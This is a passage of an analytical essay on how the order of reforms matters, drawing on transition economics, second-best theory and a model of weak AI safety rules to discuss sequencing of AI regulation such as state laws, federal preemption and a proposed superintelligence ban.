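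The study also does not show that the early losses were worth bearing. It measures share prices, not lost jobs or output, and Kaminsky and Schmukler leave open whether a country can free its financial system without becoming vulnerable to a crisis. But it does weaken the claim that liberalisation must fail if institutions come later, because many of these countries liberalised before improving their institutions and eventually had steadier markets than before.

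### Regulators on paper

Insider-trading laws existed in 62% of emerging-market cases before liberalisation began, but prosecutions had started in only 11%. Whether most of these countries built the institution first therefore depends on whether a law counts as an institution before anyone has been prosecuted under it.

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one elsewhere without doing what the original does. This can be a sensible strategy for the organisation. If foreign donors reward a government for passing a modern law or opening a modern agency, the government can win approval and money without the harder work of making the agency function.

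One of their cases is public finance in Mozambique, which rewrote its budget laws and installed an advanced information system after its civil war. On a scorecard that aid donors use, its financial management scored higher than that of every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. Its budget documents were exemplary, but nobody could see clearly how ministries spent the money. Mozambique averaged a B on measures of laws and formal systems, and a C on measures of practice. Officials said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they did not have.

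This last complaint brings in the other idea, premature load bearing. Pritchett and colleagues use the term for giving a young organisation tasks that are too complex and too burdensome, "too soon and too often", like making a beam carry a roof before it has set. The organisation fails at the tasks and loses the chance to learn, its legitimacy and the political support it needed to improve. In Mozambique the result was mild, a C for practice rather than collapse, and a single case cannot show how often overloading does lasting damage. But the idea explains how a government could follow the institutions-first rule exactly and still fail.

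The two ideas also change how to read the utility studies. Zhang and colleagues counted a country as having an independent regulator if it claimed to have an agency outside a ministry's direct control. In *Telecommunications Reform and Performance*, Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda cite Wallsten's warning that regulators may have incentives to overstate their independence. If many of the regulators in the data existed mostly on paper, a working regulator may have a larger effect than the 6% in the table. The studies would also be poor evidence for creating an agency quickly and hoping it becomes effective later.

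One advantage of creating a regulator early is that it has time to practise. An agency set up two years before the telephone company is sold can hire staff, collect accounts and make small decisions while mistakes do little harm. But it needs real work in those years, and a regulator whose industry does not exist yet may learn very little.

### When "first" becomes "never"

If countries must have strong institutions before they reform, many will wait a very long time. Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long countries would need to reach Singapore's level of state capability if they kept up their average pace since independence. For the 15 weakest, the average was 672 years. The figure is a crude extrapolation, but even a tenth of it, about 67 years, would be too long to plan a reform around.

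The fullest argument that institutions have to come first concerns democracy. In *Electing to Fight* (2005), the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that countries that begin to democratise with weak institutions are unusually likely to go to war. If a country holds elections before it has effective courts, a competent administration and a professional press, threatened elites can win votes by stirring up nationalism. Mansfield and Snyder therefore wanted these institutions in place before a country held fully competitive elections.

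Thomas Carothers, a specialist in democracy promotion, replied in *How Democracies Emerge* (2007) that this advice depends on autocrats to build the institutions. Most have little reason to, because independent courts and an impartial civil service would limit their power. They are likely to promise institutions, postpone elections and deliver neither. A few East Asian governments did build capable states before they democratised, but Carothers regarded them as exceptions. Foreign governments that accept the sequence may end up supporting a dictator indefinitely in the name of preparing for democracy.

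Carothers accepted that a country with no functioning state may have to build one before holding elections, and he did not want elections everywhere at once. He distinguished sequencing, which delays political competition until the preconditions are in place, from gradualism, in which competition starts early on a limited scale and grows alongside the institutions.

Mansfield and Snyder worried mostly about the harm early elections can do in the interim, while Carothers worried mostly about whether the second step would ever follow the first. Both could be right about the same country, and a government using the two-period test would have to estimate both the interim harm and the chance that the second step follows. Carothers's point seems strongest where the people who must build the institution would lose by finishing it.

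Kaminsky and Schmukler make a similar point about finance. If established firms in closed economies block reform, as Rajan and Zingales argued, a government that waits for good institutions before opening may wait indefinitely. But a government can free its financial markets in stages while it trains supervisors, whereas elections are harder to phase in.

### How far this carries to AI

None of these authors was writing about AI, so any lesson for it is an inference, and the differences are large. The most obvious is that AI is already allowed. More than a billion people use it, and no government can now build a regulator before the industry exists. Governments could still follow the rule literally for uses that the law forbids or reserves for people, such as prescribing medicines without a doctor, by having trained inspectors in place before they permit those uses. For most of the technology,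 governments now have to decide in what order to catch up.

Waiting also has the opposite effect in AI governance, because liberalisation removes controls and AI governance adds them. A government that delays liberalisation until it has a telephone regulator prolongs the state monopoly, and people wait longer for a telephone. If it makes no AI rules until it has a strong agency, it leaves AI activity unrestrained in the meantime. The utility studies therefore give some support to building AI institutions quickly, but none to delaying AI rules until those institutions are strong.

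This makes Carothers's warning more relevant, though different people have a reason to delay. A company that doesn't want to be regulated can argue that an agency is not ready while lobbying against the budget that would make it ready. A government selling a telephone company has something investors want, so it can settle the rules as part of the sale. Governments mostly lack this bargaining power with AI developers, who are not waiting to buy anything from them.

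Kaminsky and Schmukler's emerging markets are probably the closest match to AI, since they too opened first and improved their institutions later. Their experience suggests that institutions can catch up, though it may take five years or more. That delay could be more dangerous with AI, because share prices can recover after a crash, but some of the harms people fear from AI would be irreversible. The pressure for reform may also be weaker. In finance, it came partly from investors who could move their money elsewhere, but many of the people an AI system might harm are not its customers and can't take their business away.

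AI also changes much faster than the technologies regulated in earlier reforms. Telecommunications had a milder version of this problem. In the 17 countries that Cambini and colleagues studied, mobile subscriptions overtook fixed lines during the period and averaged nearly three times as many across it. In their 2017 estimates, having a regulator before competition made no measurable difference to the mobile market, where competition lowered prices. An AI agency that spends three years designing tests for today's models may open with tests for models that nobody uses. It seems worth building early the things that will not go out of date, such as the legal power to demand information, salaries that attract technical staff, and a quick procedure for revising standards.

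Premature load bearing, which means giving institutions tasks before they can handle them, is probably the idea that carries over best to AI governance. Pritchett and colleagues were describing states that struggle with basic administration, while the governments now writing most AI rules already run tax offices, courts and medicines regulators. But these governments are short of people who understand AI, and that can still leave an agency with duties it cannot perform. This happened in Europe when obligations under the AI Act arrived before some national authorities were ready. A new agency might start by taking incident reports from a handful of frontier developers, move on to inspections when it has staff who can question what they are told, and decide on licences only after that. This is closer to Carothers's gradualism than to a strict sequence, because the rules and the institution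 would develop together.

It would also help to judge these agencies by what they do. Zhang and colleagues had to count any regulator that a government claimed was independent, because they had no better data. An AI office with a director and a published strategy would pass that test immediately. A much better test of whether it is a working institution yet would be whether it has ever found a false statement in a developer's safety report or made a company change a product.

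## Can half of a reform be worse than none?

An agency that enforces its rules well can still do harm if it has only half of the rules it needs. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general argument for this in 1956, called the theory of the second best. A distortion is anything that keeps an economy from using its resources efficiently, such as a tariff or a monopoly. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if a government cannot remove one distortion, removing another may make the country worse off.

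### One tariff out of two

Suppose a country imports tea and coffee, which both cost 10 abroad, and charges a tariff of 4 on each. Some people buy an untaxed local drink instead. The country would do best to abolish both tariffs, but a treaty fixes the one on coffee, so the government abolishes only the one on tea.

Some people who found tea too expensive at 14 now switch to it from the local drink. The country gains between 0 and 4 from each of them, or 2 on average if tastes are evenly spread. But some coffee drinkers also switch, only because tea is now 4 cheaper. They save money, but the government loses 4 in revenue on each of them, and the country pays just as much to import a drink they like less. The country's net loss averages 2 per coffee drinker who switches. If 30 people switch from the local drink and 50 from coffee, the country gains 60 and loses 100, so it would have been better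 off keeping both tariffs.

A smaller cut would have helped, because the first people to switch from the local drink to tea gain the most, while the first to switch from coffee hardly mind which they drink. With these invented numbers, the best tea tariff is 2.5, which makes the country about 22 better off than before.

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, restates the general result for a country with an untaxed home product and two imports, one of which has a fixed tariff. If the other import is a substitute for both other goods, its best tariff lies between zero and the fixed one. If the two imports are used together, as tea and sugar might be, the government should subsidise the one whose tariff it controls, because cheaper tea leads people to buy more of the overtaxed sugar. If that import is instead used with the home product, its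 tariff should be higher than the fixed one. Even a cautious rule such as "cut the highest tariff first" can therefore make a country worse off.

Governments seldom know which goods go together. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that they should follow the ideal rule anyway. If damage grows faster the further a policy is from the ideal, a step in the wrong direction does more harm than an equal step in the right direction does good. Lipsey replies that damage does not always grow this way. In one standard model, its growth speeds up at first but slows once tariffs are high, so Ng's advice fails when the fixed distortion is large. Lipsey doubts that there is any general rule for partial reform, and wants advisers to judge each case on theory, evidence and a good deal of common sense.

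Lipsey accepts an important limit to the theory. If two parts of an economy do not affect each other, fixing one cannot do harm through the other. Lipsey knows of few proven cases in economics, but AI rules may offer some. For example, a duty to label AI-generated images seems to have little to do with a limit on chip exports, so a government could probably adopt them in either order without this kind of harm. Wiens argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2020) that the proof does not depend on tariffs or prices, so the warning can apply to other kinds of rules. But the proof shows only that half a reform may do harm, and finding out whether a particular one does requires identifying a mechanism that would cause the harm.

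### Steel that goes to the wrong factory

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) describe one way half of a reform can be worse than none in *The Transition to a Market Economy*. In their model of a half-reformed planned economy, producers may sell to private firms at any price but may charge state firms only the official price.

A half-reformed economy can send steel to a less valuable use than either the old plan or a free market would. Suppose a state tractor works can turn a tonne of steel into tractors worth 30, but may not pay more than the official price of 10. A new private workshop can turn the same tonne into garden gates worth 20, and may pay any price. If the workshop offers 12, the steel mill sells to it, and the economy loses 10 on every tonne. Under the old plan the mill had to supply the tractor works, and in a free market the tractor works would outbid the workshop.

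In practice the loss can be much larger than 10, because the tractor works also has engines and tyres that it cannot use without steel. *Reversing the Soviet Economic Collapse* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) says that most Soviet firms depended on a single supplier and had no market where they could find another. The head of an oil distribution concern complained that refineries were selling to cooperatives, which resold the oil at three times the state price while official users ran short.

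Shleifer and Vishny's figures fit this account. The value of deliveries that firms promised but did not make rose from about 2 billion roubles in 1988, when the reforms began, to 17.7 billion in 1990, and was 10 billion in the first three months of 1991 alone. Builders, who need many different materials at once, completed new capacity worth 95% of their spending in 1987 and 86% in 1990. But the share of enterprises that broke their contracts rose only from 23% in 1987 to 25% in late 1990. The government was also printing money while it held prices down, which led workers to spend time in queues and firms to hoard materials. Soviet output fell by 8% in the year to early 1991, but Shleifer and Vishny do not estimate how much of this fall came from diverted supplies.

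China freed its markets in a similarly partial way, and Lin, Cai and Li, in *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, call it the most successful of the countries leaving central planning. Lau, Qian and Roland, in *Reform without Losers*, argue that this worked because China kept enforcing the old plan while it freed trade outside it. A mill that owed 100 tonnes to the tractor works still had to deliver them, and could sell only anything it made beyond that at market prices. Partial reform on these terms can make the economy more efficient without hurting anyone, because nobody loses the supplies they had before.

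China's enforcement was far from perfect. *Corruption and Resource Allocation Under China's Dual Track System* analysed transaction records from 769 state firms and found that officials routinely diverted cheap planned goods to the market during the 1980s. *Dual track reforms* (Che and Facchini, 2007) shows in theory that this kind of reform can waste resources or create losers after all when a government's control is incomplete. *The Razor's Edge* (Young, 2000) found that Chinese local governments put up barriers to trade with other regions to protect the profits that partial reform had given them. A reply, *Blunt to sharpened razor*, notes that later studies found no lasting fragmentation of product markets, but argues that competition for such profits moved to land and capital.

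Supplies leaked in both China and the Soviet Union, but only the Soviet economy collapsed, so leakage alone evidently does not make half a reform worse than none. The result also depends on how much leaks and how much the freed part of the economy adds to output. The two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of enforcement.

### A weak rule for one of two companies

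Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that half a set of AI rules can do harm. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator sets minimum safety levels for one or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer decides how safe to make the system, and the specialist makes it safer or leaves it as it is.

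In the simplest version safety is the product's only attribute. The developer brings it to a level β0 and the specialist to a final level β1. Their payoffs are:

- Developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and δ is the developer's share of it. The cost coefficients c0 and c1 multiply squared terms, so each further unit of safety costs more than the last. If either company would lose money, it withdraws and both get nothing.

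Without rules, the specialist adds the same amount of safety, (1 − δ)r/2c1, whatever the developer has done. If the developer adds one unit less, the final product is one unit less safe and earns less, so the developer has a reason to invest. A binding floor on the specialist removes that reason, because the specialist then has to make up whatever the developer leaves out, and the developer keeps its share of the revenue while doing less of the work.

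Suppose r = 2, the companies split the revenue evenly, and both cost parameters are 0.5. The developer's payoff is then β1 − 0.5β0². Without rules, the specialist adds 1, so β1 = β0 + 1, and the developer does best by choosing β0 = 1. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires specialists, but not developers, to reach 1.8. The developer can keep its effort at 1 and earn 1.5 as before, or it can do nothing. If it does nothing, the specialist brings final safety to 1.8 alone, and the developer earns 1.8 at no cost. The specialist then earns only 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.8² = 0.18, but this is still better than withdrawing. The developer therefore cuts its effort to zero, and the rule lowers final safety from 2 to 1.8.

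The table adds other combinations of floors, worked out from the same formulas.

| Developer floor | Specialist floor | Developer's effort | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | None | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| None | 4 | 1.17 | 4 | 3.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

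Any floor on the specialist between 1.5 and 2 backfires here. Below 1.5, the developer would rather keep investing, so the floor has no effect. At 2 or above, the floor is at least as high as the safety the market already supplies, so it cannot reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed split that leaves each company a share, some weak floor on the specialist backfires.

With floors of 2 and 4, both companies earn more than they would without rules, and safety doubles. Each would like the other to invest more, because it shares the revenue that brings in, but neither can trust the other to do so. Laufer and colleagues describe rules on both companies as a commitment device, and suggest this may be one reason some firms ask for regulation.

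The fixed split matters, however, because in the full model the companies bargain over it once they know the rules. If they choose the split that maximises their combined payoff, the floor of 1.8 still lowers safety to 1.8, but the developer's effort falls only from 1 to 0.9. If they instead strike a Nash bargain, which maximises the product of their payoffs, the same floor does no harm, although a floor of 1.9 would. The effect is also small in the published example, where a floor of 0.49 under a joint-payoff bargain lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49 and the developer's effort from 0.25 to 0.245. A weak rule can therefore reduce safety slightly, but the drop to zero effort depends on a contract that the companies cannot renegotiate.

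### From where to when

Laufer and colleagues study who should be regulated rather than when governments should adopt the rules, but their model seems to imply an order. If a legislature passes the 1.8 floor for specialists now and the floor of 1 for developers three years later, safety spends those three years below 2, its level with no rules at all. The developer floor then restores it to 2. In the reverse order, safety never falls below 2.

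The answer changes with stronger rules. A floor of 4 on specialists alone raises safety to 4 at once, while a floor of 2 on developers alone raises it only to 3. A government that cared only about safety would therefore start with specialists, although that floor would leave them no profit, and in practice many might give up. So the model supports regulating developers first only when the rule for specialists would require less than the market already does. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much pressure specialists can bear until the developer rule takes effect.

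The payoffs also suggest that a developer has reason to support the weak rule on specialists and oppose the developer floor, since it gains from the weak rule (1.8 against 1.5) and would lose that gain once the floor arrived. In other accounts of partial reform, early winners block further change for similar reasons. Specialists have the opposite interest, because the floor would raise their payoff from 0.18 to 1.5, but they may be smaller and harder to organise. In terms of the two-period test, a weak downstream rule may both do harm in the interim and make the developer floor less likely to follow.

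### How much the assumptions matter

The model treats safety as a number that everyone can observe and that customers pay for. If customers paid nothing for it, an unregulated market would supply no safety, and a weak rule would have none to reduce. If they paid a tenth as much as in the worked case, perhaps because most of the harm fell on other people, unregulated safety would be 0.2 instead of 2, and a specialist floor of 0.5 would raise it to 0.5. Backfiring is therefore most plausible for faults that buyers notice, such as a medical tool that gives wrong answers. It is less plausible for dangers to the public at large, because unregulated markets probably provide too little protection against them.

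A safety floor does less to ensure safety if nobody can measure safety well. A specialist might pass the regulator's test without replacing the safety work the developer had stopped doing, particularly if the problem lay deep in the general-purpose system. The product would then officially meet a floor of 1.8 but be less safe than that in use.

Laufer and colleagues also assume strict penalties, so nobody who stays in business breaks the rules. Imperfect enforcement makes the worked example worse. Suppose the regulator can make only half of specialists comply, the rest ignore the floor, and the developer cannot tell in advance which kind it will face. The developer then does best by cutting its effort to 0.5. Safety reaches 1.8 with specialists who comply and 1.5 with the others, for an average of 1.65, which is worse than with perfect enforcement or no rule. A developer that expected almost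 no enforcement would go back to an effort of 1, so the rule does the most harm in this example when companies take it seriously but the regulator enforces it patchily.

By contrast, assuming only one developer may overstate the backfiring. At a floor of 1.8, a specialist earns 0.18 with a developer that does nothing and 1.5 with one that keeps its effort at 1. If specialists could choose between rival developers, they would pay to work with the safer one, and this competition might prevent much of the backfiring. How much it would prevent depends on how many developers have systems good enough for the job and how easily specialists can switch between them.

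When a single developer serves many specialists, a uniform floor can also help some products and harm others. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, with three specialists and a choice between performance and safety, a floor on specialists lowers safety in two of the three uses and in total. Adding a floor for the developer avoids this while still raising safety in the least safe use. This suggests checking a proposed floor against the best current practice in each industry, because the uses it could harm are those where companies already exceed it.

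### Activity that moves out of reach

The model has only one developer, which must obey the rules or leave the market. Real rules cover only some developers, so specialists may be able to build on a foreign company's system or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The half-reformed Soviet economy had the same basic problem, because firms under different rules competed for the same supplies.

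A shift to developers outside the rules does harm only if they are less safe, just as diverting steel was a loss only because the gates were worth less than the tractors. Even then, a lot of activity may have to move before the rule does more harm than good. Suppose 80% of AI use relies on developers whom a rule covers, with a safety score of 2, and 20% relies on others, with a score of 1. The average score is 1.8. If the rule raises the covered developers' score to 3, the average falls below 1.8 only if more than half of their users switch to the others. If the rule raises it only to 2.2, the average falls below 1.8 if more than a sixth switch, though the weaker rule would presumably drive fewer away. Averages are a poor guide to catastrophic risks, however, because a single uncovered developer could cause a disaster. A rule that moved the most dangerous work to that developer could make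 things worse even if nearly everyone else stayed.

A minimum standard for developers may miss foreign companies and models that are already public, while one for products applies to anyone who sells in the country, whichever system the product is built on. This is a reason to regulate specialists early, contrary to the backfiring argument. But a product standard still misses people who download a model for their own use, who may include those most likely to misuse it. A government that worries mainly about unsafe commercial products could therefore reasonably start with a strong product rule, while one that worries about misuse of the underlying systems would gain little by starting there.

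Shleifer and Vishny considered what would happen if some Soviet republics freed their prices before others. If Ukraine freed prices and Belorussia did not, Belorussian farms would sell their crops in Ukraine. Shortages would get worse in Belorussia, and its government would have to free prices too or close the border. Shleifer and Vishny hoped this pressure would spread the reform but feared it would start trade wars.

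With AI rules, the flow would probably go the other way, from the country that reforms to those that do not. A country that regulates developers alone might then face pressure to weaken its rules, whereas Ukraine's reform would have put pressure on its neighbour. The country could instead impose a kind of border control, such as forbidding companies to build products on systems that have not met the standard. Enforcing this would require a way to tell which system a product uses, and a government that expects to rely on such a control would be wise to have it ready when the developer rule takes effect.

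## Is it better to reform step by step or all at once?

If half of a reform can do harm, a government might decide to carry out the whole reform at once. Economists call this a big bang, and they call reforming step by step gradualism. They argued hardest about the two after 1989, when about 25 countries began replacing central planning with markets. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, recalls that economists had no theory of how to do this when the Berlin Wall fell. Supporters of a big bang were confident of the result, because markets had already made other countries rich. Gradualists thought the result could be very good or very bad, because nobody knew which combination of institutions had made those countries rich or how hard it would be to copy.

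### Trying one reform before the other

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modeled the gradualists' doubt. A government has two reforms that work properly only together, and it doesn't know whether the pair will suit the country. It can adopt both now, or adopt one, see what happens, and then either add the other or reverse the first. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, point out that gradualism makes no sense in this model without the uncertainty, because a government that knew whether the pair was good would either adopt both reforms at once or adopt neither.

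In this example with invented numbers, the two reforms together are equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Reversing both loses 6, and reversing one loses 2. If the government adopts both at once, it keeps a good package and reverses a bad one, so the big bang is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. If it starts with one reform, it loses 1 while that reform operates alone but learns whether the pair will work. It then either adds the second reform or reverses the first, so the gradual start is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 on average, which is better. The table changes one assumption at a time.

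| Case | Big bang | One reform first |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2 | 3 |
| The interim costs 3 instead of 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reversing costs nothing | 5 | 4 |
| The pair has only a 30% chance of being good | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| The first reform gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time | 2 | 1 |
| The second reform has a 20% chance of becoming impossible | 2 | 1.8 |

Starting gradually is better if the interim cost is less than the chance of failure times the saving on reversal. In the original case, that product is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If reversing costs nothing, the government may as well try everything at once. If the chance of success in the original case were only 30%, the government would reject the big bang but accept the first step. This illustrates one of Dewatripont and Roland's results, that gradual packages may be easier to start.

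The last two rows show that reforming step by step can easily lose its advantage. On these numbers, the first reform has to give the right signal more than seven times in eight, and the chance that the second reform remains possible has to be more than five in six. A government that starts with whatever is easiest to pass may learn little about the harder measure it plans next.

### Does an early success win support?

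Dewatripont and Roland also argue that early reforms can create supporters for later ones. Roland explains that this works best if the reforms depend heavily on each other and the popular one comes first. Suppose a government lets people open private shops, and the shelves fill, but the shops cannot last unless the government also closes loss-making state factories. Voters then have to choose between accepting the closures and losing the shops, and some who would have opposed the closures at the start will now accept them. Starting with the closures would hurt voters before they saw any benefit and build support for reversing the reforms.

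In a chapter of *Essays on optimal experimentation* written with the economist Sweder van Wijnbergen, Willems (2012) shows how an early success can instead make a reform lose its majority. They assume everyone knows that 68% of people will gain from a reform and 32% will lose, but nobody knows who. The government reforms one industry after another, and everyone in the first few industries gains. This lowers the chance of gaining for everyone else, because all the losers must be among them. Once 40% of people have gained, the other 60% have only a 28 in 60 chance of gaining themselves. If gains and losses are equal in size, this 60% majority will vote to stop the reform.

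The argument works only if voters have a fairly fixed idea of how many people will gain. If they are unsure, early success will also make them more optimistic about that number. Still, the argument might help explain Slovakia in 2006, where voters removed a reforming government although the economy was growing by 6.3% and unemployment had fallen to 10.6% from about 20% four years earlier. Willems suggests that China may have avoided the problem by reforming region by region instead of industry by industry. Presumably each region had its own winners and losers, so success in one did not mean that the losers all lived in the others.

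Climate policy has a similar debate. A carbon price creates obvious losers because polluters must pay for their emissions, while a solar subsidy creates companies that want more support. Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues argued in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015) for starting with support for clean energy, because the industries it builds will later back a carbon price. They found that most governments with a carbon price had supported clean energy first. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues traced a similar progression in Germany and California in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), where early policies also helped by lowering barriers such as the cost of clean technology. But subsidies are easier to pass, so they would usually come first even if they had no effect on later policy. The support they build may also be too weak to protect a carbon price. Australia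 began requiring electricity retailers to buy renewable power in 2001, but its parliament still repealed the national carbon price in 2014, two years after it took effect.

### Why reformers hurry

Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, gives the best-known reason to distrust a gradual start. He thought the early winners from reform were a bigger obstacle than the losers, who had worried most advisers because workers who lost their jobs, for instance, might vote out the reformers before the benefits arrived. Where governments freed foreign trade before domestic prices, for example, managers of state firms could buy oil cheaply at home and sell it abroad at the world price. These managers did not want to return to central planning, but they had good reason to stop the government from freeing domestic prices, which would have ended their profits.

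Roland sees a contradiction in arguing for a big bang on the grounds that half-finished reforms last. If the reforms complement each other so strongly that a government must make them all at once, then making only half of them should work so badly that the country soon has to finish or reverse them. But this objection assumes that the people who suffer from the half-finished reform decide what happens next. In Hellman's account, the people who profit from it can veto the next step, so it can last a long time while doing a great deal of damage.

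Martinelli and Tommasi (1997) show in *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints* that if a government cannot commit itself to later steps, and interest groups can veto reforms, only far-reaching reforms have a chance of success. Suppose factory owners would lose 3 from a tariff cut but gain 4 from a looser labour law, while unions would lose 3 from the labour law but gain 4 from cheaper imports. Both groups would accept the two measures together, because each would end up 1 better off. But if the government cuts tariffs first and promises the labour law later, the unions will already have their gain and will block the labour law. The owners can foresee this, so they block the tariff cut.

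Political opportunities can also pass. In an earlier paper, Roland describes the big bang as a way to use moments when opposition is unusually weak, and to limit what the next government can undo. Poland's first largely non-communist government took office in the late summer of 1989 and freed most of the economy in January 1990. According to Grigoriadis's lecture notes, *Transition*, it did not survive that year's election campaign. If it had taken one step and waited to learn from it, the next step would have been left to another government.

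Even Poland did not do everything at once. It freed prices quickly but delayed mass privatisation for years. Willems cites a finding that two years into the reforms, only 11% of state enterprises had been privatised or prepared for sale. A government can remove price controls in a day, but it needs years to build banks that can assess loans. A "big bang" therefore usually includes only the reforms that can be made quickly, and the economy remains half-reformed for some time.

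### What happened after communism

Hellman used World Bank scores to group the post-communist countries by how far they had liberalised, then compared the groups' output and inequality. The inequality figures are increases in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure, between 1987–88 and 1993–94.

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 (% of 1989 level) | Rise in inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
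| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

Countries that reformed partway did worst on both measures, as one would expect if partial reform makes a few people rich at everyone else's expense. Hellman cautions that the figures cannot establish causation. The five advanced reformers were all in Central Europe, close to Western markets, which may have made both reform and recovery easier.

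The table also compares countries by how far their reforms got, not how fast they went. The advanced group includes Hungary, whose government followed what Hellman calls "an explicitly gradual strategy", and Slovenia, which Grigoriadis gives as an example of gradual reform. So the figures are some evidence that finishing matters, but little evidence that a country has to finish quickly.

Voters did less damage to reform than most advisers had feared. They removed reforming governments in six of the eleven countries in the top two groups, but the World Bank's scores for all the post-communist countries fell only twice between 1989 and 1994, each time slightly. Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, used data from 25 countries to test whether the losers or the early winners were the main obstacle to reform. If the losers were, democracies with high unemployment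 should have done worst. Instead, when unemployment was high, democracies did as well as other countries on short-term reforms and better on long-term ones. This is good evidence against blaming the losers, but weaker evidence for blaming the winners, because Slantchev had no direct measure of their influence. The study also judged reform by inflation and economic growth, which depend on many other things.

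Merlevede and Schoors make the main statistical case for gradualism. Across 25 transition countries, they estimated that new reforms reduced growth at first, though this estimate was imprecise, and that past reforms raised it. They then simulated gradual and big-bang reform for an average country. Output under the big bang overtook output under gradualism after four years if there was no reversal, but stayed behind for the rest of the simulation if a reversal came in the third year.

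The better strategy therefore depends on how likely a reversal is. For a government that cares about total output over the whole transition, gradualism is better if the chance of a reversal is above a threshold of 22% to 31%, depending on when the reversal would come and whether later output counts for less. If only the final level of output matters, the threshold is 41% to 52%. For a politician who faces voters after four years, the threshold is about 8% to 12% if those voters judge by the level of output. Voters who judge only by whether the economy is growing would favour the big bang, because it returns to growth sooner.

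Merlevede and Schoors call the risks that favour gradualism relatively small, and note that 12 of the 25 countries had reversals. That rate, 48%, is above most of the thresholds, but they counted any fall in a reform index as a reversal. In the simulation, the third-year reversal takes the index from 3.3 to 2.0 under the big bang, on a scale from 1 to 4.3, and only from 2.2 to 2.0 under gradualism. Few countries may have had a reversal as large as the one under the big bang. The two that Hellman found, using a different index and a shorter period, were falls of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

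The simulated gradual reformer also keeps going until it finishes, starting again if a reversal sets it back. The simulation therefore leaves out Hellman's main worry, that such a country would stop halfway and stay there. If getting stuck is as likely as being reversed, the case for gradualism is much weaker. A reformer would do better to ask whether getting stuck or being reversed is the greater danger in a particular country than to look for the best speed in general.

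### Small state laws and the effort to override them

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties and yearly audits on developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, he signed a lighter law based mainly on disclosure. This early case fits Dewatripont and Roland's point that gradual packages are easier to start, although they were not writing about AI.

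It is less clear that the lighter laws led to stronger ones. Illinois added audits in July 2026, but the bill that Newsom vetoed had already included them, so the idea did not come from experience with disclosure. California's law had been in force for only about six months by then, too short a time for anyone to have learned much from it. If it helped Illinois, it probably did so politically, by showing that a state could regulate frontier developers without driving them away.

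The effort to override state rules began before the disclosure laws were signed. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation, as part of a budget bill. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, more than two months before Newsom signed California's law. Other state measures, such as Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, may have prompted the ban. So far, the threat of an override has not stopped states from going further. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but New York's governor signed its law later that month and Illinois followed.

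In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

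A bill that combined federal duties with an override of state laws would resemble the packages that Martinelli and Tommasi's argument favours. Many developers want one national rule instead of fifty, and safety advocates want stronger duties. If Congress overrode state laws first and promised the duties later, developers would have little reason to accept those duties. The 2025 ban offered safety advocates nothing in return, which may be one reason it failed so badly. A package solves this problem only if the federal duties are worth at least as much as the state laws they replace.

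An override could also produce the result Hellman feared. Developers that already comply with disclosure rules might be content with them and oppose anything stricter, and a federal ceiling would stop states from acting when Congress would not. It would also end the states' experiments, which are the closest thing American AI policy has to China's regional experiments. Congress could avoid much of this by setting a federal minimum and letting states exceed it, but developers would then gain less from the bargain and might withdraw their support.

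Legislators who distrust promises of later reform can also pass several steps together and start them on different dates, as Illinois did with its audits. Opponents then have to win a vote to stop the second step, rather than just prevent a vote to adopt it. A later legislature can still postpone the start date, but that is harder than leaving the date in place.

### Banning superintelligence at once

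Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite approach in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than people) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

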